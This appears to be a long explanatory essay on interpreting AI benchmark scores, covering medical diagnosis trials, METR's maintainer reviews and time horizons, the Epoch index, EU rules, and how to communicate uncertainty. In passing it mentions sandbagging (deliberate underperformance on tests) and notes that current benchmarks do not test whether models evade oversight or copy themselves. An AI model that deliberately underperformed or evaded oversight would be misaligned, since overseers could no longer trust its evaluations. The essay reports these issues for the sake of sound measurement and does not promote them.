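The step-by-step format can show whether a system asks for the right information and how much it spends to get it, which a test that provides the whole file at the start cannot. In one case in the preliminary report, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, ordered expensive brain tests for a possible reaction to antibiotics and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Across all 304 cases, o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time at an average cost of $7,850, while one version of MAI-DxO was right 79.9% of the time at an average of about $2,400.

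The AI's lead depends partly on whether the doctors could use references. On the hard cases, MAI-DxO was 3.8 times as accurate as doctors without references and 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them. The comparison also excluded specialist teams. All 21 doctors in the preliminary study were generalists, who might normally refer such cases to a specialist.

A simulation also removes some of the difficulties Bean and colleagues found. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language and has the whole file, whereas a patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question. A system that does well with the gatekeeper can choose good questions, but it may still struggle to get useful answers from a frightened person.

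Nori and colleagues point out that none of the patients in the journal cases were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease. A system that detects 83% of cases will find about eight of them. If it also wrongly diagnoses the disease in 5% of the other 990 patients, it will produce about 50 false alarms. Only about one in seven of the patients it flags will have the disease. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the 83%. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and MAI-DxO's lead on them was smaller, at 33 points instead of 47.

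The study estimated the cost of the tests but didn't measure whether any patient recovered sooner. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients, instead of the gatekeeper, will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. To find out whether patients benefit, someone will eventually have to act on the system's advice and record what happens.

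News reports don't always distinguish testing a model on real cases from using it in practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model diagnosed patients whom Beth Israel's emergency department had already treated, and matched or outperformed doctors. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro praises the paper but objects to the press release's phrase "emergency room decisions". The model gave second opinions on diagnoses and did not make decisions in real time or manage patients.

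### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Software projects have maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and sometimes reject code that passes every automated test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often this happens. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.)

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and decided whether they would accept each one, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

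Maintainers can disagree about good work, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks got an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment is fair if maintainers are as likely to reject a good change by a model as a good change by a person.

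After the adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 points below the automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or didn't fix the problem at all.

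Unlike in a normal review, the maintainers were looking at old problems without their usual automated checks, and their decisions had no consequences. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the models to pass. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best of their time.

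Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises the work after getting comments. METR therefore doesn't regard the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. A manager who reads that a model scores 60% should not expect 60% of its changes to be ready to use, but some of those that aren't ready might become acceptable after a few comments from a reviewer.

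### When a score is too low

Benchmarks can also make a model look less useful than it is. One cause is overly strict tests, which OpenAI found in coding benchmarks, but these seem to have had little effect on METR's results. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task.

Simulated users can lower scores too. In the customer-service experiment, agents did better with real people than with simulated ones on hard tasks, but worse on moderately difficult tasks. The model that scored diagnoses for Microsoft was also slightly strict. In the preliminary study, it disagreed with physicians on five of 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought it had marked a correct diagnosis as wrong.

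Even an accurate low score can belong to a useful model if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ minutes without help, and prompting the model and checking its answer takes $c$ minutes. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and the person redoes the task after every failure, the average time with the model is

$$c + (1-p)\,T.$$

Suppose a task takes a person time $T$, and prompting a model and checking its answer takes time $c$. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and the person does the whole task when it fails, using the model takes $c + (1-p)T$ on average. This is less than $T$ when $p > c/T$. For a one-hour task that takes five minutes to prompt and check, the model saves time if it succeeds more than about 8% of the time. If prompting and checking take 45 minutes, it has to succeed more than 75% of the time. A model that scores 30% could therefore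 save time on the first task, while one that scores 70% would waste time on the second.

The calculation assumes that the person catches every mistake and that a failed attempt has no value. It may help explain why AI slowed down experienced open-source developers in an earlier METR study, published in 2025. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, but the developers had to check and repair the AI's output.

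### Gathering evidence from use

The laboratory could run a pilot. It would first decide what counts as success, perhaps a plan that a senior scientist approves without major changes. It would then take real requests as they arrive, including vague ones, and randomly assign half to staff who use model B and half to staff who work as they do now. The results should include the requests people gave up on, the time they spent checking, and a separate count of serious errors.

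A small pilot can detect only a large improvement. If the laboratory's current success rate is 70%, the pilot would need about 290 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%. With 100 in each group, the measured difference would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. But even 20 requests might reveal a practical problem, such as staff forgetting to tell B which equipment they have.

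If mistakes could hurt someone, the organisation can start by recording the model's advice without acting on it. This is safer, but it can't show how people would respond to the advice. Bean and colleagues recommend starting with invented scenarios and making the tests more realistic once models succeed on them.

The pilot should compare the model with what people would otherwise do. In the medical trial, that was mostly searching the internet, and for a doctor it would include looking things up. If staff will use the model alongside their own judgement, the pilot should test that combination, because good results from the model alone may not carry over. It can also help to check what happens if the system does nothing. Caban cites a benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

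An organisation that has already used several models can check whether their benchmark scores matched their results at work. With three models, the ranking by score and the ranking by results will match exactly by chance one time in six, and with five models, one time in 120. The models also need to have done similar work for the comparison to be fair. If the highest-scoring model gets the hardest jobs, it may have the lowest success rate, which would make a useful benchmark look uninformative.

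Matching rankings don't show whether B is good enough to use, so the laboratory also needs B's success rate on the actual job. The laboratory could keep the requests from its pilot as a small private test, run them again when a new model replaces B, and then check a sample of live work.

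## How policymakers and the public read scores

A legislator or newspaper reader usually has only a model's published score, while a laboratory can try the model on its own work before buying it. The score often reaches these readers secondhand, and each person who passes it on may leave out something that affects its meaning.

### From an announcement to a rule

Suppose model B's result makes its way from the company's records into law. The wording might change like this.

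| Text | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test record | B got 174 of 198 four-option questions right, with one attempt at each | Nothing |
| Announcement | "B scores 87.9% on graduate-level science" | The answer options, the number of questions and the margin of error |
| Headline | "New AI beats scientists at science" | The name of the test, and which scientists took it |
| Minister's briefing | "AI now has expert knowledge of science" | Which model, and when |
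| Rule | "Models that score 85% or more on science tests need a safety review" | The test set-up |

Each writer shortens the text for busier readers, so even if nobody lies, the minister ends up with a claim about AI in general that rests on 198 questions.

Under the rule, only B would need a review, because A got 168 questions right, one short of the 169 needed for 85%. Yet B's lead could easily be chance. Even if B's true accuracy is 87.9%, it would score below 85% on about 12% of tests of this length. The rule also reverses the company's incentive, since a score of 84% would save it money. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites research showing that developers can deliberately make a model underperform on a test, which is known as sandbagging.

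METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a person, can lose parts of its definition when it is summarized. The definition in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes the model's chance of success, usually 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains this correctly in its account of the method, but its short summary refers to "the longest task that the model can complete" without mentioning the 50%. The headline of Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) omits both the 50% and the kind of work, though it adds that AI still fails a test of judgment.

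Numbers can also change as they pass from one report to another. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a story in *MIT Technology Review*, says that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 35-fold at the seven-month rate and 512-fold at the four-month rate.

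### What is known about readers

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them, including policy analysts, academics, and people who develop or manage products. All these groups used scores to compare models, but a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it chosen. Academics generally considered public benchmarks a suitable measure of research progress, but people in product development and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions, and some built their own tests.

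These interviews date from September 2024, and the researchers recruited some participants through others, so the results may not represent all benchmark users. The participants also knew more about AI than most newspaper readers. The city officials in Amsterdam, who said raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model, may be closer to ordinary readers.

Interviews also record what people say they do, which may differ from what they would do with a real score. An experiment could show randomly assigned groups the same result in different wordings and ask them what the model can do. If people who read "87.9% on graduate-level science" thought B could run a laboratory, and people who read a sample question did not, the difference would come from the wording.

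### A percentage is not a share of a job

B's 87.9% on a science test is the share of questions it answered correctly. Some readers may take it to mean that B can do 88% of a scientist's job, but much of a job may involve work that no question covers. If a contract lawyer spends a fifth of the week answering questions about the law, a model that answers 90% of those questions correctly would save at most 18% of the lawyer's working time, and less once the lawyer has checked its answers.

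People similarly misread METR's time horizons, taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day. METR points out that its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score. METR (2026) adds that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

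A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Asking GPT-5 to try again would not help someone whose task is among those it always fails.

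### Which humans?

"Human-level" can mean different things depending on which people the model is compared with. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared the same score with those of different groups of test takers.

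| People GPT-4 is compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays only |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates at a February sitting in Illinois | about 90th | not given |
| Candidates at a July sitting | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Many February candidates had already failed in July, so it is easier to get a high rank in that sitting. The last row is the most relevant for comparing GPT-4 with qualified lawyers. In that row, GPT-4 ranks slightly below the middle overall and much lower on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's written work than multiple-choice questions are.

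Claims that model B beats scientists have a similar problem. The PhD-level experts scored 65% on the full GPQA set, while B scored 87.9% on a subset of 198 questions. To compare them fairly, the company would need the experts' results on the same subset.

METR's hours also depend on whom it times. Its contractors average about five years of relevant experience, but they start each task without knowing the project. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors on tasks taken from METR's code, so a task that takes a contractor two hours might take one of these engineers 12 minutes. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in that time.

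### The missing scale

A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like these. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say that the first is 50% better. Likewise, a higher benchmark score can suggest which of two models is better without showing by how much.

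Suppose a model scores 80%, its successor 90% and the next version 95%. The second improvement is half as large as the first in percentage points, but each one halves the number of mistakes. Item response theory uses a third scale, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, on which the two improvements are 0.81 and 0.75, almost the same. No one can tell from the scores alone which of these scales, if any, measures ability in equal steps.

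Someone choosing which model to try first may need only a ranking. But claims such as "progress is speeding up" and "this model was a bigger leap than the last one" compare the sizes of improvements, so they require a scale on which those sizes are meaningful. Two measures made for wider audiences, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, seem to provide one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

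Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. When Lewis wrote about it in August 2026, it covered about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, though most models had results on only a minority of the benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the two-parameter version of item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as one item:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

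Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its discrimination. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% has a capability 1 unit below it, so the models are 3 units apart. Software finds the values that best fit all the results at once. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they were run on.

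Epoch AI's index is useful for ranking models and tracking progress after individual benchmarks become saturated. Epoch AI also publishes uncertainty ranges with the scores. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a lead of one or two points over it may mean little.

Epoch AI's capability scores are hard for non-specialists to interpret. Their zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't 50% more capable than one that scores 100. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale. Readers also can't tell from a score what a model can do.

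Lewis objects that the size of each step depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. Other curves can fit the data equally well and would space the models differently. Lewis accepts that this would change only the details, and is more concerned that the benchmarks have changed along with the models. Epoch AI reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. At about the same time, many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared, which suited the new reasoning models. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so the speed-up could come partly from a change in the tests.

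Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. Epoch AI points to a similar speed-up in METR's time horizon, but Lewis replies that METR's measure also joins easier tests to harder ones and could be distorted in the same way. The index therefore supports "newer models do better on a wide range of tests" much more firmly than "AI is improving twice as fast".

### What "16 hours" means

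In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 16 hours is a measure of task length, based on how long a person would take. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a person needs for a task and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

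$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The value of $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is always 50%. With $\beta$ set to 1 for illustration, the estimate and the two ends of its interval give these predictions:

| Time a person needs | 8.5-hour horizon | 16-hour horizon | 55-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 94% | 98% |
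| 4 hours | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 50% | 77% |
| 30 hours | 22% | 35% | 65% |

All three horizons imply that the model will pass nearly every one-hour task, so short tasks do little to show which horizon is right. Long tasks would distinguish them, but METR had very few. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counted only seven tasks of at least eight hours among the 170 in the original set. A later set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. If METR had five 16-hour tasks, a model with an 8.5-hour horizon would be expected to pass about two, and one with a 55-hour horizon about four.

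METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, fitting the curve again each time it redraws the tasks and attempts. If a redraw leaves out most of the long tasks that the model failed, the estimated horizon becomes very long. This probably explains why the upper limit is much further from 16 hours than the lower one. METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

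The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR (2026) found that its estimates of how long tasks take people are rough. About 80% of individual attempts by people are within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

Better results can also lower a model's time horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. This is because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves the point where it crosses 50% towards longer tasks.

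Transformer also objects that many of the tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. When METR left out the public tasks to check this, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

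The growth rate is more dependable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with various allowances for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The check couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

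Even a reliable doubling time doesn't show that ability is growing exponentially. Lewis observes that on METR's tasks, each rise of about six percentage points in the overall score corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon. A chart of the scores can therefore be fairly straight while a chart of the same results in hours curves steeply. If hours were the right scale for ability, the increase from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI.

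Doublings of an AI time horizon aren't equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

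Some critics think the measure greatly overstates what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the projection, because Naam based it on the models' scores on the Epoch index, not on METR's measurements. But METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result, so a large gap is plausible.

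In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America reports that it added longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks should make strong models easier to measure, but readers would still need the result on judgment to avoid taking the hours as a measure of work in general.

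### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators can assess with benchmarks and other tools. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII. These cover the model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and number of business and individual users.

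Annex XIII doesn't name a benchmark or set a pass mark, so a model can't escape designation just by getting one fewer question right, as model A did under the invented rule. But a company also can't tell in advance which results would count towards designation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* notes that benchmarks matter elsewhere in the Act too, including in Article 15(2), which concerns the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems.

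Researchers at the Commission's own Joint Research Centre wrote that review. They examined about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024, grouped the problems into nine areas, and concluded that people place disproportionate trust in benchmarks. They want benchmarks to meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as AI models. However, they selected papers that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks and left out most papers that introduced new ones, so their review is a good guide to what can go wrong but can't show how common those problems are.

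*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) examined whether popular benchmarks cover the risks the EU cares about. The researchers had a language model sort 194,955 benchmark questions into the EU's categories of risky capabilities and tendencies. The largest share of the relevant questions concerned hallucination. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Specialist evaluators may test these abilities separately, so regulators may have evidence about them from other sources.

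### Using one measurement to pace AI development

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies commit to common limits on their models, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before further training turns it into an assistant. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the loss curve for Anthropic's models and discussed the advantages and drawbacks of such limits.

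The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If $p$ is always one in four, the loss is 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same result as $e^{1.39}$, or 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Loss needs no answer key, and Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a limit based only on loss would have treated them the same. Lorica also summarises Anthropic's concerns that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which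 has its own safety problems, or to use the time to find better training methods.

A company could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its high loss would make it look weaker than it is.

Nobody knows how much ability a given fall in loss represents. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but this doesn't mean that the models' abilities are growing seven times faster. OpenAI also measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so other companies' figures may not be comparable.

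### Are imperfect tests better than none?

Critics argue that benchmarks can't give regulators the assurance they need. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and many such commitments require action only when a model reaches a certain level of capability. These commitments depend on accurate tests, but the funder Open Philanthropy considers capability evaluations "not on track" for this role. Safety scores can also be misleading. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites evidence that many of them rise with general capability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one.

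The case for using benchmarks anyway is that governments and companies have to make decisions even without a good test. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity would be worse than other ways of slowing development but better than no limit. They also argue that a specific number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

An imperfect benchmark can help a regulator choose which models to examine, but it can do harm if the regulator assumes that the models it doesn't flag are safe. Suppose that 4 of 20 new models are dangerous, and the regulator has time to examine seven. If it picks them at random, it will examine 1.4 of the dangerous ones on average. If it uses a benchmark that flags three of the dangerous models and four of the safe ones, and examines those seven, it will more than double that number. But if it treats the other 13 models as proven safe,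 the fourth dangerous model will go on sale with official approval, and its buyers may take fewer precautions than if nobody had tested it.

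## Writing a score up for non-specialists

A laboratory manager who has to choose between models A and B will probably read somebody's summary of the test, not the test record. The person who writes the summary can work through five steps:

1. Name the decision. The laboratory wants to know which model to buy for planning experiments.
2. Describe the task in plain words and show a sample item. "Picked one of four answers to graduate-level science questions" tells most readers more than the name of the test does.
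3. Give the score with a comparison point and a range. B got 174 of 198 right, A got 168, and blind guessing would get about 50.
4. Say what the test left out. Neither model had to plan anything.
5. Say what would change the conclusion, such as a clear lead for B on new questions without options.

The write-up starts with the decision the score is meant to inform, because that determines what else to include. For *Questioning the AI* (2020), researchers interviewed people who design AI products and found that many were reluctant to show users accuracy figures. The designers thought that lay users would struggle to interpret a percentage, and that a system might do worse on users' own data than on the test data. They wanted any account of performance to help users answer "Is the performance good enough for...", which requires knowing what the system will be used for.

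The comparison point should also suit the decision. A buyer needs the rival model's score, and someone who wonders whether 88% is good needs to know that guessing scores 25%. The write-up should omit the experts' 65%, because it comes from the full GPQA set.

### One result at three lengths

Suppose the first draft of a headline is "B outperforms A at expert science". "Outperforms" treats a lead that could easily be luck as a settled fact. "Expert" describes the people who wrote the questions, but readers will apply it to the model. "Science" covers far more than three subjects, and nothing in the headline reveals that the models chose from four options. Adding "87.9% to 84.8%" would make things worse, because it looks precise to a tenth of a point when a single question is worth half a point. A fairer headline is:

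> Models A and B too close to separate on multiple-choice science test

This headline names the kind of test and doesn't name a winner. It also avoids "equally good", because the result doesn't show that either. The percentages can come later, because a range won't fit in a headline.

A two-sentence briefing does have room:

> On 198 multiple-choice science questions, model B got about 88 in every 100 right and model A about 85. On similar questions, B could plausibly get anywhere from 1 fewer to 7 more right per 100 than A. The laboratory should try both models before it buys one, because the gap could be luck and the test didn't require either model to plan an experiment.

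The briefing gives one range, for B's lead. Readers who see a separate range for each model have to compare the two themselves and may take any overlap as proof of a tie. To calculate the range for the lead, the writer needs to know how many questions each model got right that the other got wrong (12 for B and 6 for A in the earlier example). If the company won't release those counts, the writer should say so in the briefing.

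A half-page note can follow all five steps:

> The published test doesn't show whether model A or model B would be better at helping you plan experiments, and a short trial of both on your own requests would be better evidence. Each model answered 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry by choosing one of four options. An easier question of the same kind would be how long a particle lasts, to someone watching, when it moves at 98% of the speed of light, if it lasts 2.2 microseconds on average at rest. The options are 0.44, 2.2, 11 and 56 microseconds, and the answer is 11. B got 174 questions right and A got 168, or about 88 and 85 in every 100, while blind guessing would get about 25. On similar questions, B could plausibly get anything from 1 fewer to 7 more right per 100 than A, so its lead may be luck. Neither model had to answer without options, design an experiment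 or handle an incomplete request from your staff. The company that sells both models ran the test itself, and only once. The case for B would be stronger if it kept a three-point lead on about 800 new questions, and much stronger if your scientists had to correct fewer of B's plans than A's in a trial. A new version of either model would make these figures out of date.

The recommendation comes first because some readers will stop there. The sample question is invented because printing a real one could help to spoil the test. The fourth paragraph mentions only the gaps in the test's coverage that matter for planning experiments. It leaves out translation, which the test also didn't cover, because that isn't relevant to this reader.

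### Ranges and verbal hedges

Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty makes people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some participants read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global warming.

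The table combines the results of all four experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, so −0.55 means average trust fell by just over half the typical spread between individuals.

| Added to the number | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement that it could be higher or lower | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If answers follow a bell curve, about 71% of people who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than the average person who read the verbal statement did. For the range, the figure is 56%, where 50% would mean no effect. The range's effect on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero.

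Van der Bles and colleagues point out that some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because readers may not have realised that it was uncertain. A summary should help people trust a score as much as it deserves, which for A and B means trusting the gap less. Participants in these experiments didn't notice single words such as "estimated" and "around", so writing "about 88%" probably won't warn readers that the score is uncertain.

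The wording of the range may matter too. In the third experiment, "116,000 (±99,000)" significantly reduced trust in the number, but "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" didn't. In the fourth, neither format significantly reduced trust. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was, so readers without context apparently can't tell a wide range from a narrow one. The briefing therefore adds that the gap is "small enough to be luck", instead of leaving readers to work that out from "1 fewer to 7 more".

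The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Those who read that the rate was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought it slightly less certain than those who read only "3.9%", but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second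 study, with 2,309 people in the UK, the range didn't significantly affect trust, but people who saw it rated the number no more uncertain than people who didn't. Kerr and colleagues advise against replacing a known range with a phrase like "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

Both teams studied official or scientific statistics, and the BBC readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.3 out of 7 on average. A company that publishes a score for its own product may start with less trust. Its readers might see a range as a sign of honesty or as an excuse, and we can't predict which from these experiments.

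### Frequencies and probability words

B's lead is easier to picture as "3 more right answers in every 100 questions" than as "3.0 percentage points". *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article about explaining the risk of broken bones, reports that people consistently understand "X out of 100 people like you" better than the equivalent percentage. One reason is that a frequency has to include the group it applies to. Readers who see only "88%" have to guess what it is a percentage of, and some will think of tasks at work. Writing "88 out of 100 four-option science questions" prevents that misreading. The writer should use the same denominator throughout, because "wrong on 1 in 8" and "wrong on 1 in 7" are hard to compare.

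An icon array shows the frequency as a picture, usually of 100 small figures with some coloured in. In a randomised survey about birth choices, *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* found that people read an array of 100 figures correctly more often than the other formats. But *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* cites a study of cancer screening in which people understood icon arrays and plain numbers equally well, and notes that researchers haven't agreed on which format suits which situation. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, which draws on a systematic review of health research, finds no good case yet for anything more elaborate.

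Words such as "probably" save space, but van der Bles and colleagues cite a large body of research in which people interpreted them very differently. The evidence leans towards B, so "B is probably slightly better" would be defensible, but one reader might take "probably" to mean 60% and another 95%. *Words and numbers* describes an exercise in which medical and journalism students placed phrases such as "unlikely" and "there is a chance" on a scale from 0 to 10. A writer could try this with the key word of a briefing, and if five colleagues put it in very different places, the writer should replace it with a number.

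### How far this applies to AI scores

The closest test is *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), in which participants judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive with advice from a program that was right 87% of the time. The researchers told some participants that the program's accuracy was only 70%, 60% or 50%. People followed the advice more when they saw an accuracy figure than when they didn't, even if the figure was 50%, which is no better than chance. Adding that the program "is correct 5 out of 10 times" cut trust by about 10% and removed the effect. So a percentage alone can make a system seem more credible, however low the figure, and adding a frequency may help readers notice that the figure is poor.

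Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people to judge photographs of skin for signs of cancer with an AI's help. Some saw the AI's confidence as a percentage, some saw it as a frequency, and some saw no confidence figure. Only the people who saw frequencies were more likely to change their minds when the AI was more confident, which is a more sensible way to rely on it. But when the AI was wrong and disagreed with them, they still switched to its answer in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 among people who saw no figure. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that frequencies protected people from bad advice.

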